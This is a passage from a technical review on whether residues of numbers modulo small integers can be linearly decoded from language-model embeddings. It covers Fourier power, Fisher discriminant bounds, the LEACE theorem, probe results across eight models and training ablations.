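The first term is a steady ramp with power at every frequency, and the second has power only at the harmonics. The power at frequency 0.1 is about (10A/B)² times the power at the frequencies next to it. The table below shows the results for A = 5 and a few values of B. Φ_10 is 206,250 in every row.

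| B | Power at 0.1, relative to neighbouring frequencies | Best accuracy of any linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.8 million | 100% |
| 5 | 100 | 10.9% |
| 31 | 2.6 | 10.9% |
| 50 | 1 | 10.9% |

At B = 50 the embedding is simply 5n, which records the number's size, and the spectrum has no spike. Above 50 it has a dip. The proof requires B > 45, where the power at 0.1 is at most 1.23 times that of its neighbours. Fu and colleagues illustrate the construction with B = 31, which has a visible peak but falls outside their proof. The ceiling still holds at B = 31. The blocks of ten overlap, but the residues still repeat in a fixed order except for a few numbers at the two ends, and counting stretches again gives 109.

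The row for B = 5 is a cleaner counterexample than either. Its embedding is five times the sum of the last digit and the rest of the number, so 347 is at 5 × (7 + 34) = 205. Nine other numbers, including 410, 401 and 329, are at the same point, and all ten have different residues. The 1,000 numbers occupy only 109 distinct points, and no classifier can be right about more than one number at each. A spike a hundred times as high as its surroundings can therefore occur with an accuracy less than one percentage point above chance.

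All of this depends on the two terms sharing a coordinate. On their project page, Fu and colleagues instead describe A and B as vectors on independent axes. Then a probe using only the A axis could get every number's last digit right, however large B was. Linear separability therefore depends on the direction of the within-class scatter as well as its amount.

### The shape of the within-class scatter

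A standard way to compare the two kinds of scatter along each direction is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. For a direction v it computes the ratio

vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v,

the variance of the class means along v divided by the variance within classes. Surineela, Kanakamalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex formulation for linear discriminant analysis*, describe how the search for the best direction turns into an eigenvalue problem, S_W⁻¹S_B v = λv. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B), is the highest ratio that any direction achieves. In the one-coordinate example with A = 5, it is 275 for B = 0.03 and about 0.01 for B = 5.

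Fu and colleagues bound this eigenvalue from both sides. Written with Tr(S_B) in place of Φ_T/N, their bounds are

Tr(S_B) / [(T − 1) λ_max(S_W)] ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Tr(S_B) / λ_min(S_W),

where λ_max(S_W) and λ_min(S_W) are the variances within classes along the most and least scattered directions. The upper bound holds because the variance of the class means along one direction can't exceed their total variance, and the within-class variance can't be lower than its minimum. For the lower bound, note that the T deviations μ_r − μ sum to zero and so span at most T − 1 dimensions. At least one direction must then carry a share of 1/(T − 1) or more of Tr(S_B), and the within-class variance along it is at most λ_max(S_W).

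The upper bound is (T − 1) × cond(S_W) times the lower bound, where cond(S_W) = λ_max(S_W)/λ_min(S_W) is the condition number. If the numbers scatter equally in all directions, the condition number is 1, and for T = 10 Fourier power determines the best ratio to within a factor of nine. If they scatter much more in some directions than in others, Fourier power barely constrains the best ratio.

Suppose T = 2 and the class means are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that Tr(S_B) is 1. Let the within-class variance be 100 along one axis and 0.01 along the other. The condition number is then 10,000, and the bounds place the best ratio between 0.01 and 100. If the large variance lies along the first axis, where the class means differ, the ratio is 0.01, and for bell-shaped classes the best linear classifier is right about 54 per cent of the time. If it lies along the second axis, the ratio is 100 and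 the classifier makes practically no mistakes. The two arrangements can have identical power at every frequency, because |F(ν)|² is a sum over all coordinates and doesn't show which one carries the pattern. This is how an LSTM can have more power at period 10 than a Transformer and still have residues that a linear probe can't read, as with the LSTM, an older network design, that Fu and colleagues trained on the same text as a Transformer.

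A high λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) doesn't guarantee an accurate probe either, because it describes only one direction. If a model's activations separated odd numbers widely from even ones but encoded nothing else about the last digit, λ_max would be very large for T = 10, yet a probe would be right only 20 per cent of the time. *A Harmonic Mean Linear Discriminant Analysis for Robust Image Classification* (2016) gives a small example of this problem with three classes of ten points, where the projection that maximises the total squared distance between classes leaves two of them overlapping. For ten residue classes, it is safer to look at all nine eigenvalues.

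The formula also requires S_W to be invertible, which can fail with real embeddings. The deviations within each class sum to zero, so 1,000 numbers in ten classes provide at most 990 independent deviations. In 1,024 dimensions, S_W therefore has no variance along at least 34 directions. This means that S_W has no inverse, λ_min(S_W) is zero and the upper bound is infinite.

If the 1,000 embeddings are in general position, they all have the same coordinate along 25 of these 34 directions. Along the other nine, each class collapses to a single point, while the class means stay apart. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this effect data piling and notes that Fisher's problem isn't well defined when it occurs. Data piling would also happen with shuffled labels, so it is no more evidence that the embeddings encode residues than a perfect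 training score is.

Researchers therefore have to project the vectors to fewer dimensions first, at most 990 for T = 10. Surineela and colleagues mention principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest overall variance, as an established way to do this. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) describes another remedy, replacing S_W with S_W + εI, which adds a small variance ε in every direction.

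Either choice affects the result. If the projected vectors were Gaussian noise, with no information about residues, the nine eigenvalues for T = 10 would still add up to about 1 on average in 100 dimensions, 9 in 500 dimensions and 91 in 900. Researchers can compare Fisher ratios from two models only if they treated both sets of vectors the same way, and reporting the value for shuffled labels beside them would help.

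### What equal class means rule out

Part (i) of Theorem 1 covers the case where Φ_T is zero and all the class means coincide. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about removing information from a model's vectors, proves exactly what a linear predictor can't do in this case.

The benchmark is a constant predictor, which ignores the vector and gives every number the same scores. With T equal classes and the logistic loss, the best constant predictor assigns each residue a probability of 1/T, for an average loss of log T, or 2.30 when T = 10. The theorem covers convex losses, which include the logistic loss and squared error. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several sets of scores is never more than the average of their losses. According to the theorem, the class means are all equal if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor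 has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor.

Suppose every residue class has the same mean μ, and take any linear predictor with weights W and constants b. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average scores. Those average scores are Wμ + b for every class, because the predictor is linear and the means are equal. A constant predictor that always outputs Wμ + b therefore does at least as well as the linear one.

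The converse needs only the logistic loss. Start from the best constant predictor and ask whether a small change in the weights for residue r would lower the average loss. For equal classes, the gradient with respect to those weights is

(μ − μ_r)/T.

If μ_r differs from μ, the gradient is not zero, and a small step against it gives a linear predictor with lower loss. So if no such predictor exists, every class mean must equal μ.

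Belrose and colleagues list two more equivalent conditions. The first is that no coordinate of the vectors covaries with membership of any class. The second is that every linear score has the same average in every class. For example, a score meant to detect numbers ending in 7 would be no higher on average for those numbers than for the rest.

The theorem and the identity for Tr(S_B) together imply a precise version of Fu and colleagues' part (i), and a converse. If T divides N, then Φ_T is zero exactly when no linear probe can achieve a logistic loss below log T on the N numbers. If Φ_T is positive, some probe does better than log T, but the improvement may be too small to affect accuracy, as in the one-coordinate example with large B.

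### Why "no linear probe above chance" is too strong

The LEACE theorem is about average loss, whereas Fu and colleagues' part (i) is about accuracy, and the two can differ. Suppose the ten last digits sit at the corners of a regular decagon, with digit k at an angle of 36k degrees, and every number has the position of its last digit. The classes modulo 10 are then perfectly separable, because a linear classifier with one weight vector pointing at each corner gets every number right.

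When T = 5, each residue class consists of two digits at opposite corners of the decagon, such as 0 and 5 or 1 and 6. All five class means are therefore at the centre, so S_B and Φ_5 are zero. The LEACE theorem then implies that no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the constant predictor, whose loss is log 5, or 1.61. Logistic regression trained to its optimum gives all five residues equal scores. Whichever residue it picks to break the tie, it is right for two of the ten digits, which is chance accuracy. A circular probe fitted by least squares fails too, because squared error is also convex.

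A person can write down a better linear classifier by setting all constants to zero and pointing the five weight vectors at digits 0 to 4. The score for residue r is then the cosine of the angle between a number's digit and digit r. Each of the digits 0 to 4 gets its highest score from its own weight vector, so the classifier gets all five right. It gets 5 to 9 wrong because their correct residue always has the lowest possible score, −1. Its accuracy is therefore 50 per cent (κ = 37.5 per cent), well above the chance level of 20 per cent. Giving residue 0 zero weights and a constant of 0.9 raises the total to six digits, because the classifier then gets both 0 and 5 right.

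Logistic regression doesn't find this solution because the loss also depends on how wrong the mistakes are. With weight vectors of length one, the classifier that gets five digits right has a loss of 1.02 on digit 0 but 2.64 on digit 5. Its average loss over all ten digits is 1.75, worse than the constant predictor's 1.61.

The theorem therefore covers probes trained on a convex loss, not the accuracy of every linear classifier. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for scores that rank examples in two classes. When the classes have equal means, some linear scores can still be informative, but a probe fitted to the optimum of a strictly convex loss outputs a constant. Nearly all residue probes are trained on a convex loss, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012,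 *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*).

Ben-David and colleagues also construct, for any convex loss, data on a line that one linear classifier gets almost entirely right and the loss-minimising classifier gets almost entirely wrong. A variant for parity places 495 of the 500 even numbers at 1/99 and the other five at −1, with the odd numbers in mirror image. The five outliers in each class cancel out the other 495, so both class means are zero and logistic regression is at chance. Yet a classifier that labels numbers at positive positions even and the rest odd is right 99 per cent of the time.

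*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) discusses this weakness of the mean and proposes making the classes' Tukey medians coincide instead. A Tukey median is a point as deep inside a cloud as possible, so that every flat boundary through it leaves many points on both sides. This guarantees a minimum number of errors for every linear classifier, but this minimum shrinks as dimensions are added. For 500 even and 500 odd numbers in 1,024 dimensions, the guaranteed minimum is one error.

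The literal wording also fails in high dimensions, even without outliers. Suppose 1,000 embeddings in 1,024 dimensions have equal class means for T = 10 but are otherwise in general position. The equal means impose nine linear relations on the embeddings, and removing one number from each of nine classes eliminates all nine relations. A linear classifier can then classify the remaining 991 numbers perfectly, so its accuracy on all 1,000 is at least 99.1 per cent. This classifier would probably be useless on new numbers, unlike the one for the decagon, which works for any number because it relies only on the last digit.

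We can also get the residue modulo 5 from the decagon by training a probe for T = 10 and reducing its predicted residue modulo 5. Every answer is correct. This works because the probe chooses the class with the highest score, which is not a linear operation. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) use the same step to recover a two-valued label that a linear probe can't predict directly, by first sorting the points into quadrants with a four-class classifier.

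Fu and colleagues' own Transformer may contain something like the decagon. A probe on it predicted residues modulo 10 with 86.9 per cent accuracy, but a probe for T = 5 reached only 70.8 per cent (κ = 63.5 per cent). This seems odd because a number's residue modulo 10 determines its residue modulo 5, so reducing the T = 10 predictions modulo 5 would have given the right residue at least 86.9 per cent of the time. If much of the information about last digits lies in waves of period 10 and period 2, and less in waves of period 5, a probe for T = 5 would miss information that a probe for T = 10 can use.

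## Which residues can be read from trained language models

Early work on residues in language models focused on the last digit. Later probes covered more moduli and models. Residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 could be read from every pretrained model tested, but the results for 3, 7 and 9 depended heavily on the model.

### Last digits, in figures and in words

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found residues modulo 10 while studying how models count upwards. They identified attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, that turn a token into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "7" into "8". To find out what information these heads use in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe for n mod 10. The probe reads the vector that the first MLP computes from a token's embedding, so the surrounding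 text does not affect its input.

The probe was trained on the tokens for the numbers 0 to 500, each with and without a leading space, with 10 per cent of the tokens held out. If the split was random, the training set would usually contain the other version of a held-out token (" 123" for "123"), so the held-out score may partly measure memorisation.

A harder test used 102 tokens that are not ordinary numerals: number words, ordinals like "third", Roman numerals, days and months. Each token's label came from its place in its sequence, so "twelve" and "February" both have residue 2. The probe got 94 right, while random guessing would get about ten. It failed on January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV. None of these 102 tokens had a near-duplicate in the training set, so the result is much better evidence than the held-out score that Pythia's vectors for numbers with the same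 last digit share something.

In an appendix, Gould and colleagues repeated the experiment for every modulus from 2 to 25. Held-out accuracy was highest for 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20, which tied, and lowest for 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, the six primes between 5 and 25. The probes for 19 and 20 had almost the same number of training tokens per class, so a shortage of examples can't explain why the probe for 19 did so much worse. Both probes also had twins in the training set, so twins aren't enough for a high score.

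On the words, only the probes for T = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 15 and 20 were right more than half the time. This threshold is easier to pass for small T, since guessing already gets half right for T = 2. The probe for T = 7 got none of the seven days of the week right, while the probe for T = 10 got four. Of the twelve months, the probe for T = 12 got eight right and the probe for T = 10 got ten.

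### Size without the exact number

Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for a number's size instead, training linear probes to estimate its logarithm from a model's hidden states. The estimates correlated strongly with the true values, but Levy and Geva, as well as Kadlčík and colleagues, point out that the probes rarely gave the exact number.

In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in embeddings from several major providers. Their linear models reconstructed numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, accounting for at least 95 per cent of the variance in the values. The reconstructions were still noisy, and they got worse for numbers with more decimal places and for sets that mixed positive and negative values.

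An R² of 0.95 is far too low for reading residues, because an error of just one changes the residue for every modulus. The integers from 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of 289, so a linear estimate with this R² has errors with a standard deviation of about 65. If the errors are bell-shaped, rounding the estimate gives the right integer about 0.6 per cent of the time. To be right two times out of three, the estimate would need an R² of about 0.999997. A probe that measures size well can therefore still be useless for telling odd numbers from even ones.

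### Digits in base 10

Levy and Geva tried to recover the exact number by reading its digits one at a time. They fitted their circular probes to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on numbers up to 2,000, in every base from 2 to 14 and in bases 1,000 and 2,000.

In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of held-out numbers in Llama 3 and 92 per cent in Mistral, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. The results were similar even though the two models split numbers into tokens differently. In other bases, the probes typically got every digit right for no more than 20 per cent of numbers. The probes also worked on numbers written out as words, although they were trained only on numerals.

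These scores require every digit to be right, so the probe for the last digit, which gives n mod 10, must have been right at least 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3. The last digit is therefore linearly decodable, since a circular probe is a linear classifier, even though Levy and Geva describe the representation as non-linear because the digits lie on circles.

The low scores in other bases are much weaker evidence about other residues. Numbers up to 2,000 have up to four digits in base 7. If the four probes were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would have to be right 67 per cent of the time for all four to be right 20 per cent of the time, and chance is only 14 per cent. In base 2, these numbers have up to eleven digits. A probe might read the last digit, and so the number's parity, perfectly while errors on the other ten keep the overall score low.

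Base 5 did clearly worse than base 10 but better than the other alternatives, probably because base-5 digits depend on only part of the decimal number. The last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit, and the last two decimal digits determine the second-last base-5 digit.

In base 2,000, the whole number is one digit, and the probe succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. This is expected because 2,000 targets on one circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. The probe's output has to be within 0.09 degrees of the correct angle, whereas a probe for a decimal digit can be off by almost 18 degrees.

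### Recovering the whole number from many waves

Kadlčík and colleagues argue that earlier probes failed to recover exact numbers because they had the wrong form, not because the models' vectors were imprecise. They compared four probes on the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999. Two estimated the number or its logarithm along a straight line. The other two used fixed codes for the integers, one binary and the other made of sines and cosines with many periods.

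The probe with sines and cosines did best, with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The main exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings don't show the usual wave pattern and on which the probe did poorly. Kadlčík and colleagues used 20-fold cross-validation, and accuracy dropped to zero on both of their controls, random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

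This is compatible with the failure of a single circle in Levy and Geva's experiment. A wave with a long period gives a number's approximate size, and waves with short periods can then distinguish it from its neighbours, so no single wave has to be very precise.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the method from embeddings to hidden states. They tested every layer of six models on text about times, arithmetic, medicine and cooking, again with separate numbers for training and testing. Accuracy was above 90 per cent in most cases, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers.

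They also found that in Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary sentences. Most residue probes use either bare numbers or arithmetic prompts, so their accuracy may not carry over to numbers in ordinary text.

An embedding that identifies a number exactly also determines its residue for any modulus, such as n mod 7. But calculating the residue this way requires picking the highest of 1,000 scores and then dividing, which is not a linear operation. A linear probe for n mod 7 tests whether the embeddings of 4, 11, 18 and the other numbers in their class have something in common that sets them apart. A model can fail this test even if its embeddings identify every number exactly.

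### Eight models and nine moduli

Fu and colleagues ran the widest survey of linear residue probes, training them on the embeddings of eight pretrained models for every modulus from 2 to 10. They used all integers below 1,000 that each model encodes as a single token. The table shows κ in per cent, and negative values are below chance.

| Modulus T | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Mamba-2.8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
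|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124M | 1.5B | 1.3B | 3.2B | 8B | 2.8B | 7B | 671B |
| 2 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | −3.5 | −10.4 | 34.3 | 73.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 48.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 77.6 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 98.4 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 35.2 | 60.6 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 98.1 |
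| 7 | −9.4 | −12.8 | −7.1 | −10.1 | −10.2 | 5.7 | −8.1 | 84.4 |
| 8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 29.9 | 53.6 | 54.5 | 49.5 | 41.4 | 95.4 |
| 9 | −6.9 | −8.7 | −2.9 | −1.1 | 10.5 | 30.6 | 3.3 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

For the moduli 2, 5 and 10, every value is at least 98.4. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, reaches 99.9 for T = 10, compared with 85.4 for the Transformer that Fu and colleagues trained themselves, although their model has more than twice as many parameters.

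The results for T = 3 cover almost the whole scale, from −10.4 in GPT-2 XL to 99.8 in Llama 3 8B. Three of the eight models are nearly perfect, three more are well above chance, and only the two GPT-2 models fail. Fu and colleagues write in their table caption that moduli coprime to 10 (those that share no factor with it, such as 3, 7 and 9) stay mostly at chance, which is a fair description of their results for 7 and 9 but not for 3. They describe the data more accurately in their appendix, where they note that residues for these moduli become decodable in larger or newer models.

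The high scores at T = 3 mean that the embeddings of Llama 3 8B must contain something that depends on the digits in combination, such as a wave of period 3. Separate codes for the three digits would not be enough, because the residue depends on the digit sum, and each digit on its own reveals almost nothing about the residue. For example, a random number from 0 to 999 whose last digit is 7 has residue 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 33, 34 and 33 per cent. With separate digit codes, a linear probe could only add up a contribution from each digit, and after training it would probably score close to chance.

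For T = 7, only DeepSeek-V3 has a high score. Its κ of 84.4 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.6 per cent, against a chance level of 14.3. Mamba-2.8B is next, with a κ of 5.7 and an accuracy of 19.2 per cent. Its κ is about four standard errors above zero, so the effect may be real, but Mamba lacks 123 of the 1,000 number tokens, and unequal classes could account for some of it. The other six models are below chance. On numbers of several tokens, all seven smaller models are near chance.

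The claim that language models don't encode residues for moduli coprime to 10 is therefore true only of some models and moduli. It holds for the GPT-2 models for moduli 3, 7 and 9. For models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, it is roughly right for 7, mostly right for 9 and wrong for 3. For DeepSeek-V3, it is wrong for all three.

### Moduli with factors

Parity alone can produce a score well above zero at T = 4, and residues modulo smaller numbers can likewise raise the scores at T = 6, 8 and 9. For T = 8, a probe that recovered only n mod 4 would reach κ = 42.9. Four models score below this. Mamba-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama 3 8B score slightly above it, so their probes must recover some further information. Only DeepSeek-V3's probe comes close to recovering n mod 8 fully.

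At T = 6, the scores largely follow those at T = 3. This makes sense because a number's residues modulo 2 and 3 together determine its residue modulo 6, and the parity probes are nearly perfect for all eight models. But the probes for T = 6 don't always use all the available information. In Llama-3.2-1B, the separate probes for parity and n mod 3 are right 100 and 56 per cent of the time, so combining their answers would give the correct residue modulo 6 for 56 per cent of numbers. The probe trained directly on T = 6 is right for only 46 per cent.

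Llama 3 8B shows a larger gap of this kind. Its probe for T = 3 is almost perfect, and knowing n mod 3 narrows n mod 9 to three possibilities. Guessing among them would give κ = 25, but the probe that Fu and colleagues trained for T = 9 reaches only 10.5. The embeddings therefore contain more information about n mod 9 than this probe recovers, so its low score is partly a failure of the probe.

### Size is not enough to explain the differences

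κ does not consistently rise with model size, so the table doesn't show that larger models encode more residues. In the three Llama models, κ at T = 3 rises with size, from 34.3 to 73.7 to 99.8, but at T = 4 the largest model has the lowest score, 82.0, while the smallest has 95.7. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 and does no better at T = 3.

Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B are a particularly clear case. Both replace attention with a running summary of the text, so they are more alike in design than most pairs in the table. Yet the smaller one scores 99.4 at T = 3 and the larger one 48.5. Pythia-1.4B also fits poorly with an explanation by size. It is slightly smaller than GPT-2 XL, but the probe for T = 3 that Gould and colleagues trained on it was right on more than half of the words. (They used vectors from after the first MLP and a smaller range of numbers, so the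 comparison is rough.)

The evidence that very large models encode n mod 7 comes from one model, DeepSeek-V3. It has 84 times as many parameters as the next largest model in the survey, and it also differs from the others in its training data and design. Because the survey includes no models of intermediate size, we can't tell which of these differences matters. Results for a few models with 30 to 400 billion parameters would help a lot.

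Probe results for newer models would also help. Fu and colleagues plot Fourier spectra for several, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 4 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, and find the usual spikes. But their table of residue probes doesn't include these models, and spikes alone don't show that a linear probe would succeed.

### Residues of a sum

Two studies from 2026 look for the residue of a number the model has to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a Llama model and prompts of the form "a+b=", with a and b between 1 and 199. For each period T from 1 to 150, linear probes predict the sine and cosine of 2π(a + b)/T from the hidden state at the last token. The probes fit well from about layer 15 onwards, and especially well at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20.

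At longer periods, the fit is still strong but no longer peaks at particular values of T, partly because the sums run only from 2 to 398. Over that range, waves of period 100 and 110 drift out of phase by less than half a cycle, so a probe that fits one will partly fit the other. Waves of period 10 and 11 drift out of phase by more than three cycles, so they are much easier to tell apart.

Barman and colleagues got a very different result for T = 10. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition problems of the form a + b and probed the hidden state where the answer begins. The probes were 87.0 per cent accurate for the last digit of a and 98.1 per cent for the last digit of b, but only 12.7 per cent for the last digit of the sum, just above the chance level of 10 per cent. The scores for a and b may be too high, since nearly every operand in the test pairs also occurred in the training pairs.

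The way Llama splits numbers into tokens may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Barman and colleagues use operands up to 999, so about half of the sums have four digits. Llama writes a sum such as 1234 as 123 followed by 4, and doesn't need the last digit to produce the first token. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, every sum fits into a single token, so the model always needs the last digit to produce it.

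Barman and colleagues also trained a second version of their model, in which they added a numerical code for each operand to the token embeddings. Accuracy for the last digit of the sum rose to 84.8 per cent. Accuracy for the last digits of a and b reached 99.6 and 99.8 per cent, but the code already contains a wave of period 10 for each operand, so it in effect gave the model these two residues.

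## What in training makes residues linearly decodable

Fu and colleagues trained their own models of about 300 million parameters, changing one factor at a time to find out what makes residues decodable. They trained each model on about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using the Llama 3 tokenizer.

The baseline is a 12-layer Transformer. Linear probes on its embeddings reach κ = 96.1 for T = 2, 34.9 for T = 4, 63.5 for T = 5 and 85.4 for T = 10. They stay near chance for T = 3, 7 and 9. The scores for 2, 5 and 10 rise smoothly during training, together with the Fourier power at those periods.

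### What the model picks up from text

Fu and colleagues retrained this Transformer under several restrictions. In the strictest, they replaced every number token with a number drawn at random in proportion to its frequency in the corpus, so a sentence about page 347 might instead mention page 12 or page 900. This preserved how often each number appears but removed every connection between numbers and the surrounding words, and among the numbers themselves. Probe accuracy fell to chance.

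A milder change keeps the text but replaces its numbers with a run of consecutive number tokens from other documents. A list such as 7, 8, 9 stays in order but appears in a different document. This lowers κ at T = 10 to 28.8.

The remaining restrictions limit what the model can connect, without changing the data. In one group of runs, Fu and colleagues split the text into segments with at most k number tokens each and blocked attention between segments. With k = 1, no number can interact with any other, and κ is 45.0. In another group, they cut the usual 1,024-token sequences into short windows. With a window of two tokens, the model has to predict each token from the one before it, yet κ is still 40.6.

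| Training condition | κ at T = 10 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 | 86.9% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 | 79.5% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 74.8% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 | 57.7% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 56.5% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 | 52.7% |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 | 50.5% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 46.5% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | 35.9% |
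| Numbers resampled by frequency | about 0 | about 10% |

The Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 look nearly the same in all of these models. They remain even after random resampling because the frequencies of numbers in text are periodic. People write round numbers more often than others, and a Fourier analysis of the raw frequencies has the same peaks. An embedding that recorded only how common each number is would therefore have the spikes too, but it would not separate the residue classes, since numbers ending in 7 are probably about as common as numbers ending in 8. Probes trained on the raw frequencies also perform at chance.

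The results show that a number's neighbouring words, other numbers and a long context all help, but not how much each contributes, because the restrictions overlap. Segments with only one number are short, so the model restricted to them loses distant words as well as other numbers. Similarly, a window of two tokens rarely contains two numbers. Swapping the numbers replaces information about the text with misleading information, while the other restrictions only remove information.

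A single neighbouring token is enough to reach almost half of the full score. Fu and colleagues don't identify the tokens responsible. Ordinal endings are one plausible source, since "st" can follow 21 or 31 but not 24. They can't be the only source, because numbers ending in 4 to 9 all take "th".

### How co-occurrence can arrange words in a circle

A mathematical account of how neighbouring words shape embeddings comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Their theory covers word2vec and similar methods, which give each word one vector based only on which words occur near it. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i the frequency of word i. The quantity

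M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. To a good approximation, the coordinates of the trained vectors are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix M, each multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

Suppose that N words form a cycle, as the months do, and that M_ij depends only on how far apart the two words are. March and May then have the same value as August and October. Write C(Δ) for the value at distance Δ. Multiplying M by a wave with k cycles gives, for word i,

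Σ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/N) = λ_k cos(2πki/N), where λ_k = Σ C(Δ) cos(2πkΔ/N).

The first sum runs over the words j and the second over the distances Δ. The equation follows from substituting j = i − Δ and expanding the cosine. The sine terms cancel because C(Δ) = C(−Δ). The wave is therefore an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ_k, and so is the matching sine wave. If λ_k is positive, word i gets two coordinates proportional to √λ_k cos(2πki/N) and √λ_k sin(2πki/N), which place it on a circle.

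Karkada and colleagues found that months form a circle in both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. Years, which don't form a cycle, lie along an open, rippled curve.

The theory has not been applied to last digits, but the formula for λ_k implies that a wave of period 10 has a large eigenvalue if numbers ten apart occur together in the training text more than numbers five apart. This is because the wave's cosine is 1 at distances of 10, 20 and 30 and −1 at distances of 5, 15 and 25. If co-occurrence simply falls with distance, slow waves dominate, and the embeddings mostly encode the numbers' size.

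In ordinary text, the tokens that follow a number seem to vary mainly with the number's size. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) compared number tokens by the tokens that tend to follow them in a corpus of 36 billion tokens. Plotted along the main directions of variation, the numbers formed a curve in roughly numerical order. Any pattern of period 10 would have to be present in addition to this ordering by size.

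In the idealised theory, slow waves wouldn't interfere with a linear probe, because every frequency has its own pair of coordinates. The probe could read the residue modulo 10 from the pair for period 10, as long as the embedding had enough dimensions to include it. Real text is less regular. For example, the many Wikipedia articles about the two world wars put kinks in the curve of years. Word2vec reached a κ of only 29.3 at T = 10 when Fu and colleagues trained it on their own corpus, and PPMI, a simpler method based on a table of co-occurrences, reached 27.1.

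Karkada and colleagues also tested whether months have to occur near each other in text to form a circle. They set M to zero for every pair of months and recomputed the embeddings, with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and words like this determine each month's place on the circle. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

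The runs with one number per segment are a similar test for numbers, since the information must again come from the words around each number. Those words are enough for κ = 45.0, but the score falls by almost half, while the circle of months hardly changes. This is probably because far fewer words depend on a number's last digit than on the season.

### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues next kept the text fixed and compared the Transformer with the LSTM, which dates from 1997, and two recent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. All three are recurrent, meaning that they carry a running summary of the text from token to token. Fu and colleagues trained the newer designs with two optimizers, the rules that turn errors into parameter changes. AdamW scales the step for each parameter separately. Muon evens out the update to a whole weight matrix, so that a few directions don't dominate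 it.

| Model | κ at T = 10 with Muon | κ at T = 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | not trained | near 0 |

Muon gives higher scores than AdamW for the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet, but lower scores for Mamba-2. The Mamba-2 gap could easily be noise, because it is less than two standard errors if we treat the two probes as independent, and Fu and colleagues don't report how much κ varies between pretraining runs that differ only in random seed. The Transformer's 13-point gap is less likely to be noise.

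Muon's effect on the embeddings is also indirect. In the Muon runs, Muon updated only the weight matrices in the layers, while AdamW still updated the embeddings. Changing how the layers learn was therefore enough to change how well a probe can read residues from the embeddings.

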